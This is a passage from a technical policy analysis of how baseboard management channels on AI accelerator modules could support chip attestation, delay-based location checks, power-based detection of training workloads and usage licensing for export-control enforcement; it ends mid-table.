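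Nvidia publishes more about attestation, at least for its network switches. Its external roots of trust hold certificates that lead back to an Nvidia root certificate. Nvidia does not support certificates from anyone else, which is stricter than Blocker and colleagues' draft profile. Software can fetch the certificate chain through Redfish, and Nvidia documents a Redfish action, SPDMGetSignedMeasurements, for requesting signed measurements.

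An outside verifier would need this kind of call. The documentation covers switches, so it does not prove that the HGX GPU board works the same way. But it shows that a maker can offer signed measurements through Redfish and publicly explain how to request them, which AMD and Intel have yet to do for their accelerators.

### The designs side by side

Huawei and Baidu also took part in the OAM effort, but that does not show which controller, protocol or attestation method their accelerators use. The table therefore covers only the three makers whose own documents describe their management designs.

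| | AMD Instinct MI300X to MI355X | Intel Gaudi 3 | Nvidia HGX and DGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | SMC on the baseboard; a removable card on the MI300X and MI325X | Probably the server BMC, with control logic on the board | HMC on the GPU tray |
| Protocol to the module | Probably AMD's own TSI and RMI for temperature; PLDM unknown | PLDM for control-logic updates, and apparently for sensors | Unknown |
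| Update route | One bundle through Redfish; host tool for the MI350 but not the MI300X | JTAG, PLDM or host tool for the module's control logic; server maker for the board | Bundle through Redfish, or from the host |
| Attestation | SPDM for the platform; unknown for each module | Unknown | Signed SPDM measurements documented for switches; unknown for the GPU board |
| Public documentation | Release notes and host tool guide; no sideband specification | Redfish model and host tool guide; sideband specification restricted | Update guides; attestation guide for network products |

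## Can these channels show which chip is installed and where it is?

A management controller can establish which accelerator is installed and which firmware it runs, as long as the module has its own secret key and signs replies with it. Location is harder to establish because the OAM draft does not require a positioning sensor, so an outside party has to estimate distance from how long a signed reply takes to arrive. The slow sideband wires add several hundred kilometres to that estimate, so it is only precise enough to tell some countries apart.

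### Identity: a serial number or a signature

The quick way to identify a module is to read its serial number, but OCP does not require the module to sign that number. So a controller along the route could replace it, or a dummy device could return one copied from a real chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers for a first check and then requesting cryptographic proof from a powered-on chip.

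An OAM would prove its identity with an SPDM certificate and a signature from the matching key. Under version 1.4 of DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, the key pair behind a hardware identity certificate stays the same whatever firmware the device runs. An exporter could record the public key with the serial number at the time of sale. Years later, an inspector could send the chip a challenge and verify its signature with the recorded key.

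The exporter would have to record the right key. The device may sign replies with its device key or with an "alias" key that the device key certifies. It can create new alias certificates after a reset or a firmware update, so checking against a registry of alias keys could produce a mismatch after routine maintenance. DMTF also allows "generic" certificates, which a vendor or user can define for other purposes and which don't necessarily show who made the chip. DMTF recommends, but doesn't require, a marker in the certificate that carries the hardware identity, and older devices may lack it.

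DMTF also leaves key creation to the maker, though it strongly recommends a unique key for each device. If a maker put the same key in a whole batch, a signature would prove only that the chip came from that batch. A central registry would at least reveal the problem, because the same public key would appear under several serial numbers.

### Firmware: a fresh challenge through the server BMC

An outside verifier could use the attestation route that Blocker and colleagues designed for the server BMC, if the BMC acted only as a messenger:

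1. The verifier picks a random number and sends it to the server BMC with a request for one module's measurements.
2. The BMC forwards the request. On an AMD board it would go to the baseboard controller, and on a Gaudi 3 board probably straight to the module.
3. The last controller on the route passes the number to the module in an SPDM request, and the module signs its reply.
4. The controllers return the reply and the certificates unchanged. The verifier checks them and compares the firmware hashes with the approved list.

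Along with the hashes and the signature, the controllers must return the SPDM transcript or enough information to rebuild it. The transcript is the ordered record of messages the two sides exchanged. Because the signature covers the transcript, a verifier cannot check the hashes against the signature without the transcript.

The random number also has to come from the verifier. A controller that chose its own could request a signed reply while the approved firmware was running, save it, and present it after the firmware had changed.

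Even a valid reply describes the module at only one moment. The owner could restart it with different firmware an hour later, so a regulator would want to repeat the check at irregular times. Alias certificates could help, because a maker can derive the alias key partly from the firmware's hash, so that different firmware would produce a different key.

Nvidia's network devices use SPDM 1.1 with the P-384 curve (NVIDIA, 2025). This combination fits neither OCP profile, so a common verifier would need to support several versions and algorithms, which is a modest software job.

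### Location: distance from delay

GPS is unreliable for locating chips because it works poorly inside data centres and is easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. The study recommends measuring delay instead.

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The time covers the journey in both directions, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is:

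distance ≤ ½ × 200 km per ms × reply time in ms

Each millisecond of reply time therefore adds 100 km to the radius of a circle around the landmark. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

The owner can delay a signal but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply shows very little about where the chip is. IAPS suggests that the regulator investigate any chip whose reply takes longer than a fixed limit, since the chip could be in a forbidden location.

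The time limit depends on the landmark's distance from China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from China's southern island of Hainan, so a landmark there could allow about 20 milliseconds. Bangkok is a little over 800 km from the Chinese border, so its limit would be about 8 milliseconds. The limit covers everything between the question and the answer, including work inside the server.

Light travels faster through air or a vacuum than through glass, at about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a radio link could in principle beat a time limit based on fibre. Using the higher speed closes this gap but makes each circle 50% wider, so a landmark needs a shorter time limit to exclude the same place. From its trials with real network delays, IAPS expected that chips that are where their owners say they are would often fail such a test, perhaps more than half the time, because internet traffic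 rarely takes the direct route. In one IAPS example, a packet from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km between cities about 7,500 km apart.

### How much distance the sideband adds

At 1 MHz, one byte takes 9 microseconds on SMBus. A 300-byte signed reply takes 2.7 milliseconds, which adds 270 km to the radius.

The 300-byte figure is realistic for the draft profile by Blocker and colleagues. An SPDM challenge reply contains the device's signature, a 32-byte random number, a hash of the certificate chain and, if the verifier asks for it, a hash summarising the measurements. With P-521 and SHA-512, the signature takes 132 bytes and each hash takes 64, so the reply is about 300 bytes once the remaining fields are included. With P-384 and SHA-384, the total is closer to 235 bytes. A certificate chain can be much longer, so the verifier should fetch it before it starts timing.

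The transport adds a little more. According to DMTF's *MCTP SMBus/I2C Transport Binding Specification*, each packet has eight bytes of headers and a one-byte error check. With the usual 64-byte payloads, the reply needs five packets, or 345 bytes in all. The request adds about 50 bytes. At the different bus speeds that DMTF supports, the two messages have these effects:

| Route to the module | Transfer time | Added to the radius |
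|---|---|---|
| SMBus at 1 MHz | 3.6 ms | About 360 km |
| I2C at 400 kHz | 8.9 ms | About 890 km |
| SMBus at 100 kHz | 36 ms | About 3,600 km |
| PCIe | Well under 0.01 ms | Less than 1 km |

These are best cases, because a device may pause the SMBus clock while it catches up. These pauses can total at most 25 milliseconds, a limit discussed in a forum thread on MCTP (techenthuist and pmschoeller, 2023). A pause of that length would add another 2,500 km.

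Signing also takes time. It might take around a millisecond on a security processor with dedicated circuits, but more than 100 milliseconds on a small controller that signs in software. AMD and Intel do not seem to publish figures for their modules. An SPDM device can state an upper limit for the time its cryptographic work takes, but a verifier needs the lower limit to correct for signing time. On a UBB, the request may also pass through Redfish on two controllers, where 10 milliseconds of processing would add 1,000 km to the distance estimate.

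The sideband could still work for Singapore, where a 1 MHz bus would leave about 16 milliseconds for signing, processing and the network. For Bangkok, the same bus would leave less than 5 milliseconds. A board with a 100 kHz bus would fail in both places.

Quantum-resistant signatures would be a bigger problem. SPDM 1.4 supports several, including ML-DSA, whose smallest standard signature is 2,420 bytes. Sending that signature alone over a 1 MHz SMBus takes about 22 milliseconds, more than the total allowance for Singapore. A location check designed for today's short signatures might stop working when makers switch to the longer ones.

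#### Why a regulator cannot just subtract the delay

If a regulator subtracts a module's normal processing time from the total reply time to estimate distance, the owner could make the chip seem closer than it is by speeding up the processing. Suppose processing normally takes 8 milliseconds and the landmark receives a reply after 10. The regulator would infer 2 milliseconds of travel and place the chip within 200 km. But if the owner has cut the processing time to 3 milliseconds, the signal could have travelled for 7 milliseconds, and the chip could be up to 700 km away.

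The owner could save time by switching the management port to I3C, which can run at 12.5 MHz and would cut the transfer from 3.6 milliseconds to about 0.3. Replacing a slow controller or running the chip's clock faster could also save time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) identifies the same weakness in any timed calculation, since an owner who speeds it up can move the chip farther away without the response arriving late.

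A regulator can safely subtract only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the reply, and would have trouble proving what that time is. If the regulator subtracts nothing, the bound is still valid, but the circle is larger.

#### PCIe and self-timed checks

Transfer time over PCIe is negligible, though signing and software still add delay. But modules are not required to support management messages over PCIe, and the usual route depends on the host's operating system. For an owner who wants to prove where a chip is, that dependence hardly matters, and PCIe is the better choice. The BMC is also less practical because administrators usually keep it on a private network with no route to outside servers.

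Petrie and colleagues propose that the device could contact the landmark and time the exchange itself. If it stopped its clock when the landmark's answer arrived and signed the result afterwards, the measured time would not include signing. The device could also report only that it was in an allowed area, not its position. For an OAM, this approach would require new firmware, a clock that the owner could not alter, and a way to confirm that the answer came from the real landmark.

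### What researchers have measured

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most precise published test. Alpay and Alpay rented servers with Nvidia GPUs and located them through RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes. After discarding one faulty reading, they used 168 probes to place a B200 server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest probe recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the server within 79 km of that probe. All 11 false locations failed the test. A server with an older V100 had fewer probes nearby, and they placed it within 270 km of its claimed site.

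The result depends heavily on the landmarks. Another server, in Sofia, measured delays to 30 distant landmarks, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test rejected nine of 11 false locations but could not exclude Reykjavik on timing alone.

These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. In the B200 test, the probes timed the server's response to a network packet, not a reply from the GPU, so the 44 km result locates the server's network connection. Alpay and Alpay link that location to the chip with a separate "fingerprint", a map of small differences in how quickly each part of the GPU reaches memory. A signed reply from an OAM would connect the chip to the timing more directly, but the measured time would include the signing and sideband delays.

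Tee and Happel also use fingerprints, because someone with laboratory equipment might extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer from elsewhere. Their program makes the parts of a GPU compete to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip, and a new starting number produces a new pattern, so an owner can't reuse old answers. In a trial on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time.

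Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so the method is much better for identifying a chip than for locating it. If the running time varied by 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, which corresponds to 2,900 km. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the patterns survive ageing, transport and changes in temperature. A similar program might help identify AMD or Intel modules that lack keys, but someone would have to record each chip's patterns while its identity was certain, ideally before sale.

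A physical check would avoid the timing problem. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Data centres already replace failed chips, at a yearly rate of about 0.45% in one group of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs. An OAM is easier to send than a whole server, and an inspector with a suitable baseboard could challenge its key on arrival. The owner would go without the module for a few days unless BIS lent a replacement.

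### What Nvidia and AMD have offered

Nvidia has gone further than its competitors. Researchers had already built a basic delay-based prototype for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing its own version, which measures delays to servers that Nvidia runs. It is due first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, in addition to the firmware work.

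In December 2025, Nvidia announced a related product, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Because customers choose whether to use it, a company could use it to reassure a regulator, but a smuggler would leave it off.

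AMD does not appear to have announced anything comparable for Instinct. It could deliver a location feature through its firmware bundles, but the feature could identify each chip only if every module had its own key.

### The Chip Security Act

US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would require high-performance chips in two export-control categories to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The categories depend on performance rather than manufacturer, so the bill could apply to AMD and Intel accelerators as well as Nvidia's.

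The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main requirement, which is that within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department must require exported chips to have a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them, using techniques "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. Commerce can choose between signed replies to landmarks and on-site audits, so the bill could take effect without any chip ever sending a signed reply. For modules without keys, audits might be the only option that meets the "feasible" test.

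The bill was not law as of early December 2026. Its supporters hope to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by October. Rehman expected the final text in December. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China. It does not name the bills, so it is unclear whether they include the Chip Security Act.

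#### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, replied in November that Nvidia's own representatives had told him they could do it. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, so this claim relies on the account of one of the bill's supporters. Still, Nvidia's development work makes it hard to argue that the method is infeasible on its newest chips. The objection is stronger for products whose makers have not shown that each chip can sign a reply.

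Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking would not work at scale and that a chip's location reveals little about how it is used. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A location check cannot distinguish the two, but it could detect a chip that had left Singapore, which regulators now struggle to do. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress says BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. The article cites a reported case in which smugglers moved more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

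Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that BIS has very few resources for following such supply chains. Its investigators could start with a list of chips that had stopped replying. The list would not cover chips in transit or in a warehouse, because a chip needs power and a network connection to reply.

Foreign customers may also object to American chips that report to American servers, and CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve trust in US technology. IAPS answers that its method does not allow secret monitoring and lets owners prove roughly where their chips are. Some customers will find this less reassuring than others, particularly if replying to the servers becomes a condition of keeping an export licence.

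Rehman supports location checks but finds the bill too weak, because "periodic" audits might give owners time to move evidence and a one-year deadline is slow. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It favours delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, but warns that their shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on one, and having an independent, BIS-certified organisation run the landmarks. Testing first seems sensible for OAM hardware, since a trial would show which modules can sign a reply and how long they take.

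## Can these channels measure or limit what a chip computes?

The standard channels do not report how many operations a chip has performed or what kind of work it is doing. OCP's r2.0 draft covers power, temperature, errors and inventory, which operators need to keep servers running. To apply a threshold such as the EU's 10^25 operations, a regulator would have to estimate the number of operations from those readings or get extra data that each maker defines. A management controller can slow a module or turn it off, but it has no standard way to allow one kind of work and block another.

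### What Redfish and the makers add

Redfish includes fields for usage data. In the design by Blocker and colleagues, each GPU on a UBB has an entry called ProcessorMetrics. DMTF's definition of that entry, reproduced in OpenBMC's *ProcessorMetrics v1*, includes BandwidthPercent, the processor's "bandwidth usage", which is typically between 0 and 100. The definition does not define 100% for an accelerator, so two makers could calculate it differently.

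A percentage is a poor substitute for a count anyway. Nvidia's utilisation figure, for example, is the share of time the GPU is running any program, so it can be 100% while most of the arithmetic units wait for data. Counters inside the chip are a closer measure, and Nvidia's H100 has some. But Blocker and colleagues list counters only as a "future direction", for engineers who want to tune performance. Intel's sample record for a Gaudi 3 module includes states such as "powerFault" and "memoryCleanup", which describe the module's condition, not its workload.

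### Recognising training from its power use

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers it learns from data, while inference uses the finished weights to produce answers. Both start with a forward pass through the model. Training then runs a backward pass, which works out how to change each weight, and an update, which applies the changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Some proposed treaties would restrict training but allow inference, so researchers have tried to tell the two apart without looking at anyone's code or data.

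*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It used nine readings that Nvidia's management software provides, taken once per second: GPU and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host. The recordings covered about 117 GPU-hours on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop GPU to the B200. Accuracy stayed above 99% on each GPU model when the classifier was built only from recordings of the other eight.

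They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. The classifier caught every disguise it had seen before, but only 43% to 87% of new disguises that exploited full knowledge of an earlier version of it. Rahman and Tajdari treat such an informed opponent as a disaster scenario. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, argues that it would be the normal case under a treaty, because two states that distrust each other would both insist on inspecting the classifier. The post suggests publishing the algorithm but keeping the timing of the measurements secret.

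Baseboard readings could be frequent enough for this method if a UBB matches the one reading per second required of PCIe cards. A bigger problem is that, of the nine kinds of reading Rahman and Tajdari used, OAM r2.0 calls only power and temperature crucial. Their 98.2% figure depends on all nine, and they did not test AMD or Gaudi hardware.

Power alone would probably still reveal ordinary training. *Training vs inference*, a page of technical notes, quotes a study in which training changed power use by up to 37.5% of provisioned capacity within two seconds, while inference changed it by up to 9%. One reading per second could catch many of the larger swings. A baseboard controller also monitors all eight modules at once, and the power use of modules working on the same training job should tend to rise and fall together. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that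 ran across several GPUs, though their classifier also used readings other than power.

#### Faster measurements from outside the chip

Anyone who controls the software that reports a chip's readings may be able to forge them or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, bypassed that software by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200. They took 10 million samples per second in five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

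The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because it causes a short, deep dip in power. Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy barely changed when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one sample in 256, which still left about 39,000 samples per second. A baseboard sensor that reports once per second would often miss the dip or average it away.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training. For each one, the table shows how often they detected the hidden training, first with a classifier trained on no disguises and then with one trained on the other three.

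| Disguise | No disguises seen | Other three seen |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the weight update into small pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the training down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training steps with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Training only a small set of added weights, mixed with decoy inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra test for the power dip | 90–100% | 98–100% |

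The disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would hurt a company racing its competitors. The LessWrong post points out that this may not deter someone preparing for catastrophic misuse, who can spend more money and wait longer.

Such a probe would be harder to attach to an OAM. The H200 in the experiment was a PCIe card with its own power cable, whereas an OAM draws power through the connectors underneath it. A clamp on the baseboard's power cable would record the combined current of all eight modules, a setup Gargiulo and Kulp did not test. Measuring each module separately would require fast current sensors on the baseboard itself.

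#### Checking a declaration

An inspector could instead ask the owner what a chip is doing and check that its power use fits the answer. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 with about 200,000 samples per second. Its detector flagged anything that differed from recordings of the chip sitting idle or running permitted inference, so it needed no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

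The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the inspector forgets to include a permitted workload, the detector usually makes the mistake obvious by raising constant alarms. But if the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold reduced detection of one hidden training run to zero. The detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so a simple test with known training would not have exposed the problem. Kimpson used a small model (168 million parameters) and did not test disguises tailored to the detector.

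### A month of energy, converted into operations

These methods identify the type of work, but a threshold such as 10^25 operations depends on the amount of computation. Suppose a board of eight AMD MI300X modules runs for 30 days, and each module's power sensor averages 750 watts over that time, the maximum on AMD's data sheet. Smith and Alla give each module a peak speed of 1,307.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

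1. **Energy used:** 8 × 750 watts × 720 hours = 4,320 kilowatt-hours, or 1.56 × 10^10 joules.
2. **Energy per operation at peak speed:** 750 ÷ (1.3074 × 10^15) = 0.57 picojoules. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.
3. **Operations:** dividing the energy used by the energy per operation gives 2.7 × 10^22.

At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations in a month would take about 370 boards, or nearly 3,000 modules. Changing the assumptions changes the estimate for one board as follows:

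| Assumption | Operations in a month |
|---|---|
| 16-bit work at peak speed | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| The same, with actual power 2% below or above the reading | 2.66 to 2.77 × 10^22 |
| The same, with actual power 10% below or above the reading | 2.4 to 3.0 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit work at 40% of peak speed | 1.1 × 10^22 |
| 8-bit work at peak speed | 5.4 × 10^22 |
| 32-bit matrix work at peak speed | 0.34 × 10^22 |

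The ±2% accuracy that OAM recommends is good enough, because the other unknowns are much larger. The number format alone changes the estimate by a factor of 16. Chips also rarely reach their published peak. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ran simple matrix multiplications on an Nvidia A100 and reached 79% of its published 16-bit peak and 49% of its 8-bit peak. Real training spends more time moving data, so it would usually reach a smaller share of the peak.

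The calculation would be meaningless if a sensor reported an estimated maximum, which DMTF's accelerator model allows. A board with eight modules using such sensors could sit idle all month and still appear to have performed 2.7 × 10^22 operations.

Live utilisation data would narrow the range. *FLOP around and find out* describes an estimator for training runs that combines this data with power readings. A regulator would then have to trust the utilisation data as well as the power readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that today's GPUs provide no trusted utilisation figure and examines whether timing and memory behaviour could reveal utilisation instead.

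The firmest upper limit is the chip's highest published speed multiplied by the time it could have run. For this board, that is 5.4 × 10^22 operations in a month, all of them 8-bit. A regulator could calculate this from the specification and the length of the month, without a power sensor.

### How much computing a power meter could miss

Energy readings cannot reliably lower that limit, because the owner can change how much energy each operation uses. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured from 0.786 picojoules per operation, for 8-bit operations on zeros, to 19.5 picojoules, for 32-bit operations on data chosen to use more energy. The number format accounted for a factor of 13.5 and the data values for a factor of 1.9.

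They then calculated how much extra work an owner could hide. In their scenario, the owner declares a certain number of operations, and the inspector raises an alarm only if the chip uses more energy than that work could possibly need. A dishonest owner runs the declared work as cheaply as possible and spends the leftover energy on something else:

hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in idle energy) ÷ energy per hidden operation

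The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the inspector could confirm that the declared work was 16-bit. On the A100, each 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, a hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51 picojoules, and idle power was uncertain by about 41 watts.

In the worst case, the declared work filled 42% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, and the owner could hide up to 1.16 times as many operations as the chip could perform at 16-bit precision in the whole period. The figure can exceed 1 because the A100's published 8-bit speed is twice its 16-bit speed.

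This limit combines the values most favourable to the cheater, and it may be that no real program can achieve them all at once. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran an actual attack, in which an honest run and a cheating run used the same energy. The cheating run hid operations equal to 41% of the chip's capacity. The same percentage on the MI300X board would be 1.1 × 10^22 hidden operations a month, though an MI300X may not behave like an A100.

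The inspector could lower the limit from 1.16 to about 0.34 by rerunning the declared work on trusted hardware, but only if the inspector knew the original clock speed. Without it, the limit would stay near 1, because a chip's voltage changes with its clock speed and the energy per operation changes with the voltage. An OAM could supply a clock-speed reading over PLDM, but r2.0 does not require the reading or a signature on it. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle state lowered the limit to 0.059.

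### Power caps, resets and switching off

The section on power capping in OAM r2.0 is a single sentence recommending that the module's supplier provide a tool for in-band capping. It does not define a way for a management controller to cap power itself.

Blocker and colleagues go further for accelerators on PCIe cards by requiring effecters, the PLDM counterpart to sensors, through which a controller changes settings. If the hardware supports them, a card must have an effecter that caps its total power, and its management controller must have effecters for a reset and for a return to default settings. Caps on individual GPUs are optional. On a UBB, the Redfish data include "Controls" entries, which are a natural place for a power cap.

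A power cap limits computing only indirectly. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly proportional to voltage squared times clock speed. Suppose a cap made a chip run its clock 20% slower at 10% lower voltage. Switching power would fall to 0.9² × 0.8, or about 65% of its original level, while the chip kept 80% of its speed. The owner could also use a smaller number format. According to Smith and Alla's figures, an MI300X at half speed could perform as many 8-bit operations per second as it performs 16-bit operations at full speed.

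The four PWRRDT# power levels have the same weakness, and a regulator would have to test every model to learn how much slower it ran at each level. The levels could still serve as a graduated penalty. A module whose licence had lapsed could run slowly for a few weeks before anyone turned it off, giving the owner time to correct a mistake.

Holding a module in reset or cutting its power stops all computing, including permitted work. Either measure can also destroy recent progress, because operators of long training jobs save their work at intervals, in checkpoints, and an unexpected shutdown loses everything since the last one. A module without main power cannot answer requests for its identity or location, so cutting power would also suspend those checks.

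These controls also depend on who can reach the controller. The draft security profile by Blocker and colleagues requires a device to prove its identity and report its firmware, but sets no rules for who may change a power cap. Unless a maker adds them, a controller that can impose a cap can presumably remove it.

### Usage licences inside the chip

A usage licence would let the chip enforce a limit itself. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 proposal by James Petrie for "offline licensing", in which a chip's firmware requires a licence but does not need a permanent connection to whoever issues it. On an OAM, such a scheme could work as follows:

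1. The module generates a random number and sends it to the licensing body with its identity.
2. The licensing body signs a licence for that chip, with the random number and an allowance, such as 10^21 operations or 30 days of use.
3. The server BMC passes the licence to the module, which checks the signature with a public key in its firmware or hardware.
4. The module subtracts its use from the allowance and permanently stores the balance, so that a restart cannot restore it.
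5. When the allowance runs out, the module slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

Existing sideband channels could deliver the licence. Blocker and colleagues define a header for makers' private messages that allows up to 255 bytes of data. A P-384 signature takes 96 bytes, which leaves 159 for the licence. A quantum-resistant signature of 2,420 bytes would need several messages or a file transfer.

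The rest would be new. OAM r2.0 already requires unchangeable memory for keys and security version numbers, but it does not require an operation counter, a clock the owner cannot alter, or storage for a balance. Some chips may have suitable counters and spare storage that a firmware update could use, but others would need a hardware redesign. An allowance based on running time would be easier to build than one based on operations, but it would count an hour of light work the same as an hour of heavy training.

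A licence could therefore set a precise allowance, whereas a power cap only slows the chip. The licence would still not distinguish permitted from prohibited work. To do that, the chip would need something like Rahman and Tajdari's classifier in its protected firmware, and it would misclassify some work, as that classifier does.

### Wrongful and malicious shutdown

Those errors would matter a great deal if the chip acted on them automatically. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of 30-second windows from non-training workloads as training. At that rate, a module doing only permitted work would cause about 88 false alarms a day. The errors probably cluster in certain workloads, so some owners would see none and others hundreds.

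Kimpson's detector did much better, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event is too few to establish a reliable rate, but the same frequency across 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. It would be safer to have a person investigate alarms from either system than to let them trigger a shutdown.

An attacker could do more damage with the controls than with false readings. In large training jobs, all the chips usually wait for the slowest one at each step, so reducing one module's power could slow thousands of others. An attacker might not need a special governance feature to disrupt a job, since management controllers can already reset modules, and AMD has had to fix security flaws in its SMC.

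The key that signs licences would be a new target for attackers. With an operation allowance, a thief who stole the key could issue unlimited licences, but could not stop a chip that already had a valid one. If the system also accepted signed shutdown orders, the thief could disable every chip that trusted the key. A system without shutdown orders would be safer if the key were stolen, but its licensing body could stop a chip only by refusing its next licence.

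If chips stop working when their licences expire, a failed licence server, a lost network connection or a dispute between governments could disable chips whose owners had done nothing wrong, including chips that hospitals or emergency services relied on. Longer licences would make such failures less urgent, but they would also let a smuggled chip run for longer. With a 90-day licence, a chip stolen the day after renewal could work for another 89 days. Letting chips run at reduced speed for a period after expiry would make an accidental cutoff less disruptive, but it would also give a smuggler some extra computing.

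## Which checks still work if the server's owner opposes them?

A check can still work against the owner's opposition if the module signs its reply with a key the owner cannot reach, or if the module enforces a limit itself. Power readings, inventory records and shutdown signals lack this protection because they pass through the owner's controllers and wires. The owner can also withhold a signed reply, so a regulator needs a rule for chips that do not respond.

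### The owner as the attacker

Security engineers usually start from a threat model, a description of who might attack a system and what they can already do. For a data-centre server, the attacker might be a stranger on the network or a dishonest customer who rents the machine, and the engineers are trying to protect the owner. In a governance check, the attacker may be the owner, who already has the administrator's password and physical access to the server.

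OCP's r2.0 draft suits a server whose owner cooperates with checks much better than one whose owner opposes them. For example, it lets someone with physical access reopen a debug port, and a regulator would have to treat that person as a suspect.

Some owners would go further than others. A company that just wants to avoid scrutiny might put off updates or unplug a network cable. With a few skilled engineers, it could rewire the sideband, replace a sensor, or install its own firmware on the server BMC and send out false readings. A state laboratory might extract a module's secret key and imitate that module anywhere.

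These attacks also differ in how well they scale. Altered BMC firmware works on every server of the same model, but engineers would have to repeat the soldering on every board. If each module has its own key, a laboratory would have to extract the keys one at a time.

### Who controls each part of the path

A reply starts at the module's root of trust, which the chip maker controls as long as only the maker's keys can authorise firmware. If the chip allows a full transfer of ownership, the customer can take over that control, and a signed report may then describe firmware that the customer wrote. In either case, the server's owner decides when the module has power and when it is updated.

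The reply then crosses the sideband, which the management controller operates. OCP's draft does not require the module to sign or encrypt sensor and inventory messages. It does require the module to let the controller set alarm thresholds and clear error states. An owner could therefore clear an error with an ordinary command, without forging a message.

On an AMD board, the reply goes next to the baseboard controller. AMD writes the controller's firmware, but the owner has the administrator's account and physical access to the removable card that holds the controller. Intel's Gaudi 3 boards probably have no such controller, so the reply would go straight to the server BMC. The server maker normally supplies the BMC's firmware. OpenBMC's code is public, so an owner whose server accepts home-made firmware could install a modified version without needing to find a security flaw.

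The owner controls the network inside the building and can block, delay or redirect traffic there. The verifier controls only its own computer, which holds the maker's root certificate and the list of approved firmware. The owner could control everything between that computer and the chip.

### Signed and unsigned evidence

| Check | What it depends on | What a dishonest controller could do |
|---|---|---|
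| Identity, by SPDM challenge | The module's key | Block the reply |
| Firmware, by signed measurements | The module's key and start-up code | Block the reply |
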